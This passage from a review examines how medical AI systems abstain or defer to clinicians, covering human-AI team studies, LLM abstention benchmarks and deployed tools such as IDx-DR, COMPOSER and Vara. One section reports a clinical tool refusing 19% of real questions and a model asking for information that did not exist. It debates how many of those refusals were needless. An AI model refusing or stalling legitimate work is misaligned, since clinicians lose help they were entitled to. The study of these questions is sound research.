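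The deferral message helped in the wildlife experiment but led to missed treatments in the respiratory study. Bondi and colleagues think their participants inferred that a deferred photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. The clinicians in the respiratory study also rated cases as slightly more difficult when the AI deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI), but they still missed treatments. The display is probably the more important difference. The wildlife task had only one question, so no other prediction could draw attention away from it. That would fit the explanation based on availability bias, but the participants, stakes and images also differed. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other datasets or levels of expertise. An experiment with clinicians and a single yes-or-no diagnosis would help to separate the explanations.

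### When the clinician decides every case

The clinicians in the respiratory study made every decision, including those for which the AI gave a score. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) distinguishes this arrangement, in which a policy controls only what the human sees, from learning to defer, in which the model's prediction is final on accepted cases. If the clinician always decides, the team-error formula must use the error rate of clinicians who have seen the AI's prediction instead of the selective risk. Abstention can also change that error rate.

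Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how an AI's abstention affects whether people accept its advice. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on all eight, while the other saw "No advice available" on two chosen at random. All the advice given was sound. The researchers measured how often people changed their answer to follow the advice on the last two decisions.

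Among the 30% who rated their own financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance from 38% to 53%. Among everyone else, acceptance went from 73% to 68%, a difference that could be chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that people who trust their own judgement get tired of weighing it against the AI's, and that an AI that sometimes abstains reduces this effort. But the group that always got advice was also told twice to switch to another option, even if their first choice was already good. Irritation at that advice may explain some of the gap. If the effect carries over to confident senior doctors, abstention could make them more willing to accept good predictions. It would also make them more willing to accept confident wrong ones, which the experiment did not include.

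### From a deferral rate to reviewer hours

The time that deferral requires is the number of cases multiplied by the share deferred and the minutes each deferred case takes. The minutes per case are easy to get wrong. Bondi and colleagues estimated that deferring 1% of about 109,000 wildlife photographs a month would take people at most 3 hours, compared with 302 hours for looking at all of them. The 302 hours assumes ten seconds per photograph, but they also say that easy ones take about one second, which would bring the total down to about 33 hours. Deferral would still save most of the work, but the deferred 1% would account for about 9% of those 33 hours. A hospital that defers 30% of its scans should likewise expect to keep more than 30% of the reading time if the deferred scans are the slow ones.

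The choice of gate can greatly change clinicians' workload. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, compared two learned gates for finding pleural effusion on chest X-rays. Both reached an F1 score of 0.96, but the gate that used the model's uncertainty deferred 36% of patients, while the other deferred 69%. Clinicians using the first gate would have 330 fewer X-rays to read per 1,000 patients.

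Waiting times rise much faster than the deferral rate. In the simplest model of a queue, patients arrive at random, one clinician reads the deferred cases, and reading times vary widely around an average of $s$. If deferred cases take up a share $\rho$ of the clinician's time, the average wait before reading starts is

$$W = s\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Suppose the system sees 32 patients an hour and each deferred case takes six minutes to read.

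| Deferral rate | Deferred per hour | Share of clinician's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.8 | 48% | 6 minutes |
| 20% | 6.4 | 64% | 11 minutes |
| 25% | 8.0 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 30% | 9.6 | 96% | 144 minutes |

Raising the deferral rate from 25% to 30% adds two hours to the average wait. Above about 31%, the clinician can't keep up and the backlog keeps growing. A two-hour delay is fine for a routine eye screening result but dangerous for a patient with sepsis.

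The number of deferred cases can also vary from day to day. A cut-off chosen to defer 25% of patients on average may defer 30% of them on a Monday. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) notes that balancing work over a month is not the same as balancing it daily, and sets a limit for each expert in each batch of cases.

Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every deferral, however many cases are already waiting for review. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) makes the loss depend on the delay in getting a human review. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language models that can pass queries to busy experts, proves that the loss from one more deferral never falls as the queue gets longer. The best policy in that model defers a query only while the queue is shorter than some limit.

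If the cut-offs changed with clinicians' workload, the system would accept predictions on a busy afternoon that it would have deferred on a quiet morning. This may well minimise total harm, but two patients with identical scans would get different treatment because of who else was waiting, and an auditor could no longer check the rule just by looking at two approved numbers. A hospital could instead keep the cut-offs fixed and have the clinician read the most urgent deferred cases first. Those patients would wait less, but the total workload would stay the same.

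There is less evidence on how a full queue affects attention. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using the AI's output because engaging with it was so demanding. They also cite research on alert fatigue, in which clinicians accept fewer recommendations when they receive very many. Both concern advice that arrives alongside ordinary work, so they are only indirect evidence about a queue of deferred cases.

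### A queue made up of hard cases

Deferred cases differ from ordinary ones. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* reports on software that outlines liver tumours on scans. When one model deferred its least confident 30%, the 35 deferred cases had a median tumour volume of 1.9 millilitres, and in 22 of them the software had found no tumour. A clinician reading these cases would mostly be looking for small tumours, often with no outline to start from, so their error rate on ordinary liver scans would be a poor estimate of their error rate on these.

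Deferral also changes the mix of diagnoses that clinicians see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained models to find pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse) on chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed it. The study compared a threshold on the model's confidence with two methods that learn when to defer. When each method deferred about 10% of all the X-rays, it deferred between 38% and 48% of those with pneumothorax. At those rates, if 3.2% of incoming patients had a pneumothorax, 12% to 16% of the patients deferred to clinicians would have one.

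To test whether the mix of classes affects people, the researchers asked 226 members of the public to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Smooth galaxies made up half of the pictures for one group, 90% for another and 10% for the third. The researchers had removed pictures on which human annotators often disagreed, which helps separate the effect of the mix from that of difficulty.

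People were less accurate on whichever kind of galaxy made up most of their queue. They recognised 72% of smooth galaxies when the mix was even, 62% when most of the pictures were smooth and 79% when few were. Based on an exploratory analysis, Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and wrongly switched answers after a long run of identical ones. Accuracy did not decline over the 150 pictures, so tiredness is unlikely to be the cause, but classifying 150 galaxies is much less demanding than reading difficult scans for a whole shift.

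The result conflicts with findings from airport security and breast screening, where people tend to miss rare targets. It isn't clear which pattern radiologists would follow with a deferral queue. In the pneumothorax example, the gate raises the share of patients with the condition from 3.2% overall to at least 12% among those deferred. If radiologists miss some findings because those findings are rare, such a queue could make them better at finding a pneumothorax.

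### What this means for thresholds and gates

A learned gate usually estimates the clinician's chance of being right from readings made without any deferral message, so the estimate can be wrong even if the staff never change. Suppose that, in those readings, clinicians are right for 90% of patients of a certain kind and the model is right for 85%, so the gate defers these patients. If the message and the unusual queue lower the clinicians' accuracy by seven points, as much as treatment accuracy fell in the respiratory study, clinicians are right for only 83% and the gate should have let the model decide.

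Retraining the gate on clinicians' readings of deferred cases would partly correct this. But the new gate would defer different patients, which would change the queue and perhaps the readings again. The retraining data would also include no new readings of cases the old gate accepted, unless the hospital sent some of those to clinicians too.

A fixed threshold has the same problem, because the loss assigned to a deferral is partly a guess about the clinician. The earlier screening example used a loss of 20 for a missed disease and 0.5 for a deferral. If clinicians miss the disease at the rates of missed treatment in the respiratory study, the expected loss from a miss for a patient with a 10% chance of disease is 0.62 at the rate without AI (0.10 × 20 × 0.31) and 0.84 at the rate after a deferral message. Both exceed the 0.5 that was meant to cover the whole loss from deferring.

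Recent clinical studies still tend to simulate the clinician. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a 2026 study of emergency departments, uses written rules for when a clinician would accept a prediction. Under one rule, clinicians always accept it for patients who are elderly, take many medicines, have at least five chronic conditions or arrive with a severe complaint, and accept it 20% of the time for everyone else. Under another, they accept only predictions that the patient is worse off than they had thought. These rules cover predictions that clinicians see, but the respiratory study suggests that simulations also need a rule for how clinicians react when the system withholds one.

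Changing the message clinicians see when a system defers may be easier than changing the rule that decides which cases it defers. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. A hospital could also follow "the model defers to you" with the share of past deferred patients who turned out to have the condition, which would make it harder to read the message as a sign that the condition is unlikely.

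## Whether language models defer when a clinician would

The message "the model defers to you" gave clinicians no reason. A large language model could give one because it answers in text. For example, it can write that it can't choose a dose without a kidney function test. But it can also recommend a dose just as fluently when nobody has done the test.

Developers can train a language model to abstain in its own words, which makes the model its own learned gate. Alternatively, they can let it answer every question, score each answer with separate software, and withhold the answers that score below a fixed threshold.

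### Training a model to abstain

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared the two approaches. One of the training methods they tested, TruthRL, gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is

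$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

which is above zero when $p$ is above 0.5. A perfectly trained model would therefore follow Chow's rule with a cut-off of 50%. If abstaining earned a reward of $r$ instead of 0, the ideal cut-off would be $(1+r)/2$, or 25% for a reward of −0.5 and 75% for a reward of 0.5.

In practice, changing the reward had little effect on coverage. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on three sets of questions with each of these rewards, and coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. So a hospital that wanted a more cautious model could not count on getting one by retraining with a different reward.

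The researchers set the outside cut-off so that both systems answered the same share of questions, which let them compare the quality of abstention. They then separated the errors avoided by withholding wrong answers from those avoided by giving better ones. Suppose a model would get 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and abstains on 300. If it would have been wrong on 85% of those 300, the 700 answers it gives include 145 errors, a rate of 21%. If training also corrects a net 35 of those answers, the error rate falls to 16%, although the model is no better at choosing when to abstain.

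Of the questions on which TruthRL abstained, the original model had got an average of 84.3% wrong. When an outside cut-off was applied to the original model instead, the share was 84.6% with a good confidence score but only 59.5% with a simple one. These figures are approximate. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, the same confound that Feng and colleagues found in image classifiers.

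Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only to answer correctly, then applied an outside cut-off. The table gives the average error rate on answered questions for three abstention-training methods and for outside cut-offs set to the same coverage.

| Abstention training | Error rate with that training | Original model with a cut-off | Accuracy-trained model with a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
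| R-Tuning, which teaches the model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, with a reward of 0 for abstaining | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, which adjusts the credit for abstaining during training | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Across all three rewards, the accuracy-trained models had an error rate only 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average, and this advantage came entirely from one of the three models. TruthRL was slightly better on the other two. The stronger argument for the outside cut-off is that it performs about as well and can still be adjusted.

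None of this evidence is clinical. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they answered general-knowledge questions from memory. Such questions are usually fully specified, so a model fails because it lacks a fact about the world, whereas in a clinic the missing fact is often about the patient.

### Scoring a written answer

A cut-off applied outside the model needs a confidence score, and the simplest is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. This score can understate the model's confidence in a diagnosis that has more than one name. If a model assigns 45% to "heart attack" and 40% to "myocardial infarction", its total probability for that diagnosis is 85%, but the score for the answer "heart attack" is only 45%.

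Semantic entropy avoids this problem. The software runs the same question through the model several more times (ten in the study by Zhang and colleagues), groups answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. In another method, probing, developers train a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. Probing takes little computation, but the developer needs access to that activity and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet may not have that access.

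A score can also become less reliable when developers improve the model. Training the Llama model to be more accurate often made its own confidence scores much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe refitted after the training stayed more reliable. A hospital should therefore recheck its score after every update, even one that makes the answers more accurate.

In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) present a medical model that receives a list of possible decisions, such as diagnoses, and returns a probability for each one instead of writing text. They compared it with a text-writing model built on the same base and trained on the same images. In three of four kinds of task, the new model's measured mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy was between a ninth and a 126th of the text-writing model's. Accuracy was similar, except that the new model was worse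 at counting blood cells. But the new model also received more detailed training signals from each image, so the output format may not explain the whole gain. Tang and Chen say the results are not evidence of clinical readiness.

A list of diagnoses with accurate probabilities would work with the cut-offs described earlier, but only for questions whose possible answers can be listed in advance.

### Exam questions with a missing fact

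*Knowing When to Abstain* tests models on medical questions that lack an important fact. The researchers took multiple-choice questions written for medical students and doctors, used a language model to find and delete the detail that mattered most for the answer, and added an option to abstain.

Annotators judged 49 of the altered questions and thought that a clinician would abstain on 38 of them. The Qwen models tested on this subset abstained on only five of those 38, a recall of 13% (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 27%). Even at the upper end of that range, the models would answer most of the questions on which a clinician would abstain.

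The models also abstained on two of the 11 questions that the annotators considered answerable. The researchers conclude that needless abstention was rare, but the models abstained only seven times in total. Of those abstentions, 71% were on questions where a clinician would have abstained, compared with the 78% expected from choosing questions at random. Seven abstentions are too few to show that the models chose badly, but they give no sign that the models could tell the two kinds of question apart.

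The instructions may have lowered the recall. The basic prompt told the model that exactly one option was correct and asked it to "make your best effort and select the correct answer". A model that follows this instruction has a reason to guess, unlike a doctor with an incomplete record. But prompting with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning made little difference to how often models abstained, and the Qwen models abstained slightly less with their reasoning mode on.

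An external threshold on uncertainty would probably have missed many of these questions too. The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, in which a longer list of possible answers means more uncertainty. Deleting the crucial fact from a question lengthened the list only a little. Adding the option to abstain lengthened it more, but part of that increase may come from having one more option to list.

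### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. Later work suggests that the problem persists, though it uses different tests. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues removed the correct answer from medical questions and offered "I abstain" as an option. The models often chose a wrong answer anyway, according to *Decide, Ask, or Defer*. This test doesn't need annotators, because every other option is wrong by design. But it measures whether a model can reject a list of wrong answers, and a clinician given that list might name the right diagnosis instead of deferring.

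Tang and Chen interpret both studies as evidence that a model's tendency to abstain has little to do with its accuracy. If so, more accurate models won't necessarily abstain at the right times.

### Asking is different from deferring

The annotators in *Knowing When to Abstain* had to answer "yes" if a clinician would defer, request more information or order a test, even though these three actions lead to different care.

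A yes-or-no abstention score is the same whether a model requests a missing electrocardiogram, refers the patient to a cardiologist without one, or asks an irrelevant question, because in each case the model has declined to give a diagnosis.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* measures deciding, asking and deferring separately. It tests models on 50 synthetic patients, such as a 32-year-old man with shortness of breath and a wheeze. Each patient is shown with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of their information, which makes 200 test cases. The model could give a diagnosis, ask for more information or defer to a clinician, and it wasn't told beforehand whether any facts remained unrevealed. If it asked, it chose one question from a list of unrevealed facts, received the answer and then had to decide or defer.

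In 137 of the 200 cases, three current models, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, did not all choose the same action. Even with all the information revealed, their choices differed for 37 of the 50 patients. At that stage, Gemini gave a diagnosis for 92% of patients, while Qwen asked for more information about 50%, although there was none left.

On a yes-or-no score, Qwen's requests at that stage would look like caution. In a clinic, they would achieve nothing unless somebody had planned for them, because the information they ask for doesn't exist and the model has not passed the patient to anyone. A system that lets a model ask for information therefore needs a rule for requests that can't be met, such as automatic deferral.

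#### Whether asking helped

The researchers compared questions that Qwen chose with questions picked at random from the same list. Qwen gave a diagnosis in 68% of 105 cases after its own question and in 57% after a random one. It gave the correct diagnosis in 44% of all cases after its own question and 38% after a random one, a difference that could be due to chance. When it gave a diagnosis, it was right about 65% of the time after its own question and 67% after a random one. The extra fact from its own question seems to have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more reliable.

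Montreuil and colleagues' rule for ordering a test assumes that the system can predict how much the result will reduce errors. Qwen's results suggest that a language model can't reliably predict this from the prompt alone.

The researchers also gave Qwen the same 200 cases with only two options, diagnosing and abstaining. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of cases:

| Options available to Qwen | Correct diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | No diagnosis |
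|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 105 | 32 | 63 |
| Diagnose, ask or defer | 78 | 30 | 92 |

With the option to ask, Qwen gave 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones, so its selective risk rose from 23% to 28%. Among the 50 patients, it gave seven fewer wrong diagnoses when all the information was available but five more when information was missing, which is when asking was supposed to help.

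This doesn't show that the two-option design is safer. The model could ask only one question, while a doctor taking a history would ask many. The researchers also had no reference standard for the right action, so they could count wrong diagnoses but not needless deferrals or useful questions. The prompt described the task as a synthetic benchmark and told the models they were "not providing patient care", which may have made them less likely to defer. GPT also ran with reasoning turned off, so the differences between models may be partly due to their settings.

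### A clinical tool that declined 19% of questions

UpToDate Expert AI, a commercial tool that doctors already use, reportedly declined to answer 19% of real clinical questions in a study published in *Nature Medicine*, while general-purpose models declined far fewer (Lesaca, 2026). In *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer*, Lesaca, a psychiatrist, argues that a benchmark would count these refusals as failures even though some may have protected patients.

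CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* reports that the study had 12 US clinicians rate answers to 100 real questions without knowing which system had written them. A rate of 19% therefore means 19 refusals. The general-purpose models did better overall than UpToDate Expert AI and a second clinical tool, OpenEvidence. An earlier version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), tested the same two tools against older general-purpose models on 1,000 benchmark items.

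Both companies have criticised the study. JMIR, a journal of digital health, reports that OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in the method, and asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the study. The researchers entered questions into the clinical tools through their web pages but reached the general-purpose models through programming interfaces. Some of the 19 refusals could therefore have come from safety filters or hidden instructions in the web product rather than from the underlying model.

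The refusal rate alone can't show whether the tool was right to decline. With the same 19% rate, the tool would be mostly right if clinicians agreed that 15 of the 19 questions lacked a fact needed for a safe answer, but mostly wrong if the general-purpose models had answered 15 of them correctly and safely. The researchers would also have to check the answers to the other 81 questions for safety, because a tool can refuse often and still miss the cases where refusal matters most.

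The reason for each refusal matters too. *When silence is safer*, a review of abstention by language models in healthcare that led to the MedSAFE framework, distinguishes between high uncertainty, incomplete information and requests that a model should refuse. A tool may be right to decline when its reference library has no suitable article, but that doesn't show it would notice a missing kidney test. Lesaca proposes similar checks, including whether the tool identified the missing information and directed the user somewhere safe. He also wants dangerous errors to count for more than harmless ones, much as they do under the unequal losses in the screening example.

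When a reference tool declines to answer a doctor's question, the doctor is already caring for the patient and can look up the answer elsewhere. When a chatbot gives the same refusal to a patient at home, it counts as deferral only if the chatbot also puts the patient in touch with a clinician.

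## Clinical systems that already abstain, and how they were tested

Researchers have tested at least three abstaining systems on patients in ordinary care: IDx-DR for diabetic retinopathy, COMPOSER for sepsis and Vara MG for breast cancer. They mostly tested whether each system worked as a whole, so readers have to infer the effect of abstention from figures meant for another purpose.

### Unusable photographs in IDx-DR

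IDx-DR abstains only when its photographs are too poor to grade. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, the FDA authorised it in April 2018, and it is now called LumineticsCore.

For the trial behind that decision, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care offices. Office staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The staff had three attempts, then three more after drops widened the patient's pupils. A certified photographer then took more detailed images of the same patients, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the system's answers. An outside company held the locked software, so the manufacturer couldn't adjust it during the trial.

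Of the 852 participants with a reference grade, 819 (96.1%) got a result. Among those 819, after statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). In raw counts, the system missed 25 of the 198 people with disease and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 without it, so its selective risk was 11%. About 4% of negative results and 27% of positive results were wrong. These last two rates would differ in an ordinary clinic, because the offices had recruited extra people with high blood sugar.

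The trial report says sensitivity exceeded its target of 85%. The trial formally tested only whether it exceeded 75%, and the confidence interval includes values below 85%.

The quality check could not help the 25 people whose disease was missed, because their photographs had all passed it. It isn't clear whether the check is a fixed threshold or a learned gate. Abràmoff and colleagues describe it as AI-based but don't explain how they set the cut-offs. In practice it works like a fixed threshold on image quality, because it applies the same locked standard to every patient, and nothing in their description suggests that it learned from mistakes made by the diagnostic algorithm or by clinicians.

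How often the system abstains depends heavily on how hard the staff try to get usable photographs. Of the participants who got a result, about 65% had them at the first attempt, and 24% needed drops to widen their pupils. Without drops, the system would have given no result to roughly a quarter of the 852 participants instead of 4%. A busy office might well skip the drops, which can take up to half an hour to work.

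The system may also abstain more often for some groups than for others. The researchers compared the 819 people they could fully analyse with the 73 they could not. Of the 73, 48% had a clouded lens or one that couldn't be graded, compared with 10% of the 819. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the 819. The researchers report no significant difference by race, although chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But the 73 include 40 people who lacked a reference grade as well as the 33 for whom the system abstained, so it's unclear from this comparison whether the system abstained more often for Black patients.

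The trial also couldn't show what happens to a patient after a refusal, because every participant went on to the certified photographer anyway. But that design did reveal that ten of the 33 refused patients had the disease. The sensitivity of 87.2% excludes those ten. A later study, *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, calculated accuracy with and without patients who had no photograph or a "not analyzable" result, and every sensitivity and specificity fell when the researchers included them.

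### What US rules require of retinal software

US regulations now have a category for retinal diagnostic software. eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* lists the special controls for it, which are conditions that a manufacturer has to meet. They include:

- clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and the predictive value of positive and negative results, with confidence intervals
- data on how much the results vary with the operator and the camera
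- a training programme on taking good photographs, and a test of whether the training works
- a protocol describing which technical changes could affect safety or effectiveness
- a label warning that the device gives only a screening diagnosis and that the patient must be advised to get follow-up care.

None of the controls mentions abstention or sets a minimum share of patients who must get a result. The closest requirement is to test performance across "the range of available device outcomes" and summarise it on the label for each output. If "insufficient image quality" is an output, as it arguably is, a manufacturer would have to report how often the device gives it, and perhaps how many of the patients who get it have the disease. But a manufacturer could argue that the clause covers only diagnostic results, since sensitivity and specificity have no obvious meaning for a patient without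 one.

The requirements on operators and cameras may matter more in practice. If one office gets usable photographs from 96% of its patients and another from 75%, the difference is probably due to the staff, the camera or the use of drops. A manufacturer has to study the staff and the camera.

### How COMPOSER marks an hour "indeterminate"

COMPOSER's abstention is about the patient's data as a whole, including how much of it is missing. Each hour, the system does the following:

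1. A neural network condenses the patient's vital signs, blood results and other data into a short list of numbers.
2. The software compares this list with two stored collections of earlier examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. The less the list resembles the examples in a collection, the higher its oddness score $\eta$.
3. For each collection of $M$ examples, the software calculates the share that are at least as odd as the new patient:

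$$p = \frac{\#\{i : \eta_i \ge \eta_{\text{new}}\}}{M}.$$

4. If $p$ is 0.05 or less for both collections, the hour is "indeterminate". Otherwise the system goes on to calculate a risk of sepsis.

Suppose each collection has 1,000 examples. If 30 of the septic examples and 20 of the others are at least as odd as the new patient, the values of $p$ are 0.03 and 0.02, and the system abstains. If 80 of the others were at least as odd, instead of 20, it would make a prediction.

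In the development study, Shashikumar and colleagues found that COMPOSER rejected between 25% and 28% of the hours without sepsis in intensive care and between 14% and 16% in emergency departments, far more than the roughly 5% that its cut-off of 0.05 might suggest. This is probably because the stored examples are not typical patients. The developers chose them by how complete their data were and how well the model had predicted them, and searched for the selection that scored best on a measure that penalises missed sepsis more than false alarms. COMPOSER therefore applies a fixed cut-off to a score that the developers tuned to the model's past performance.

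An abstention by COMPOSER is usually temporary, because the system tries again an hour later with newer data. This is an advantage over a single screening visit. In a typical group of patients, COMPOSER rejected every relevant hour for only about 1% of those with sepsis. This is the best evidence that abstaining does little harm, although it comes from stored records.

The evidence that abstaining helps is harder to interpret. In intensive care at a second hospital, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that would mean a drop from about six false alarms an hour to fewer than one. The developers credit the "indeterminate" label. But COMPOSER also gives less weight to old measurements, and the simpler network apparently did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining. A fairer test would have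 run COMPOSER twice on the same records, once with the label and once without it.

### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

COMPOSER went live in December 2022 at two emergency departments in San Diego. When a patient's score passed the alarm threshold, a nurse who opened the chart saw an alert and could message a doctor from it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, by Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, compared patients with sepsis from before and after the launch.

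In-hospital mortality was 9.5% among the 1,152 patients treated after the launch. The researchers estimated that it would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER, a reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives saved in five months. Mortality among the 5,065 earlier patients was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The rest of the estimated reduction comes from a statistical model that predicted higher mortality in the later period, after accounting for season, patient numbers, COVID-19 and other factors. The prediction may be right, since sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter, but the study had no concurrent group without COMPOSER to check it against. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

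Even if COMPOSER did save those lives, the study can't show that abstention helped. Every patient after the launch had the version that abstains, and the hospitals also trained and surveyed their nurses around the same time. Boussina and colleagues included only patients with sepsis, but the "indeterminate" label falls mostly on patients without it, to spare them false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how the alerts affected patients without sepsis.

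Abstention might still have helped indirectly by limiting false alarms. COMPOSER produced only 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, and nurses answered more than half of all alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. When they gave that answer, patients got antibiotics sooner. Nurses who received several false alarms per shift might have ignored more alerts. This is a reasonable guess, and a hospital could test it by randomly assigning patients to COMPOSER with or without the label.

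The study's main results don't cover what happened to the indeterminate patients. Since only a score above the threshold triggers an alert, an indeterminate patient probably looked the same to the nurse as one at low risk. The later version in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* adds another pair of fixed cut-offs, on the prediction rather than the data. Scores between these cut-offs are treated as uncertain and passed to a language model. In this range, the share of alarms that are correct is low and barely changes with the score.

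### Referring uncertain mammograms

The German company Vara developed the AI for two large studies of breast cancer screening. The first, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), simulated a system with two cut-offs on a score between 0 and 1. The system labels a mammogram normal if its score is below the lower cut-off and suspicious if it is above the upper one. A radiologist reads everything in between without seeing the AI's output.

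The researchers set both cut-offs on one set of mammograms and then kept them fixed. At their preferred setting, 97% of the cancers in that set scored above the lower cut-off, and 98% of the normal mammograms scored below the upper one. The system would have labelled the remaining cancers, about 3%, as normal, and these would be missed deferrals. The table shows the results at two screening sites whose mammograms the developers had not used before. Its first column gives the percentage of cancers above the lower cut-off and of normal mammograms below the upper one.

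| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Mammograms the AI labels normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Both, cut-offs at 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, cut-offs at 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, cut-offs at 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was worse than the average radiologist when it had to decide every case, but better when it could abstain on the cases in the middle. The preferred cut-offs also worked at the two new sites, which is encouraging for fixed thresholds, although the sites belonged to the same national programme.

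In the last three rows, moving from the first pair of cut-offs to the third raises sensitivity by 6.5 points, lowers specificity by almost five, and leaves many more mammograms for the radiologist.

Leibig and colleagues also reported an AUROC of 0.982 among the accepted cases alone, compared with 0.951 for all cases. Some of that increase is expected, because removing cases with intermediate scores leaves mostly very low and very high ones. For a woman whom the AI has labelled normal, it is more useful to know how many such women have cancer, which the AUROC doesn't measure.

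The simulation probably overstates the system's performance, because it assumes that radiologists accept every confident label and leaves out cancers that appeared between screening rounds. Those cancers include tumours that both original radiologists had missed, so if the AI also labelled such a mammogram normal, the mistake would not appear in the results. Vara paid for the study and employed several of the researchers.

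### The PRAIM study

The second study, PRAIM, evaluated the approach in routine screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 German sites between 2021 and 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each radiologist could choose between Vara's viewer and an ordinary one.

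The viewer tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert marking the area of concern, but only after the radiologist had called the mammogram unsuspicious. It left the remaining 42% or so unmarked. Radiologists read the tagged mammograms too, so the AI made no final decisions, and its abstention determined only what the radiologists saw.

After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. Much of the difference in detection comes from the adjustment, since the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The rates needed adjusting because some radiologists had used the AI viewer for the mammograms tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers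 in the comparison group. The researchers learned of this during the study and changed their analysis plan. The result held under several other methods of adjustment, but a randomised trial would have avoided the problem.

The alerts have the clearest benefit. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 of them and changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The study doesn't yet show how many cancers were among the alerts they rejected.

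#### Cancers among the "normal" mammograms

PRAIM also reports what radiologists found in mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal:

| | At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | Neither did |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms tagged normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 10,000 tagged mammograms | 1.3 | 2.3 |

An error rate of one or two in 10,000 is very low, but it includes only the cancers that radiologists noticed. The difference between the columns is a reason for some caution, because at the rate in the right-hand column, radiologists with the AI viewer would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. Automation bias could explain the gap, since a radiologist who sees a "normal" tag may look less carefully. The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged mammograms and 30 seconds for unmarked ones. But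 radiologists with the AI viewer recalled slightly more of these women, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The gap may also be due to chance, since the numbers are small, or to the radiologists choosing which mammograms to read in which viewer.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer readings, while the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI and the recall rate 15.0% lower. This calculation subtracts the 20 cancers that radiologists caught in the AI group, but it can't account for cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which will come to light only when women develop symptoms or return for their next screening. The researchers plan to look for these after two to three years. Until then, the results are better support for a trial of leaving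 mammograms unread when the AI is confident they are normal than for adopting the practice.

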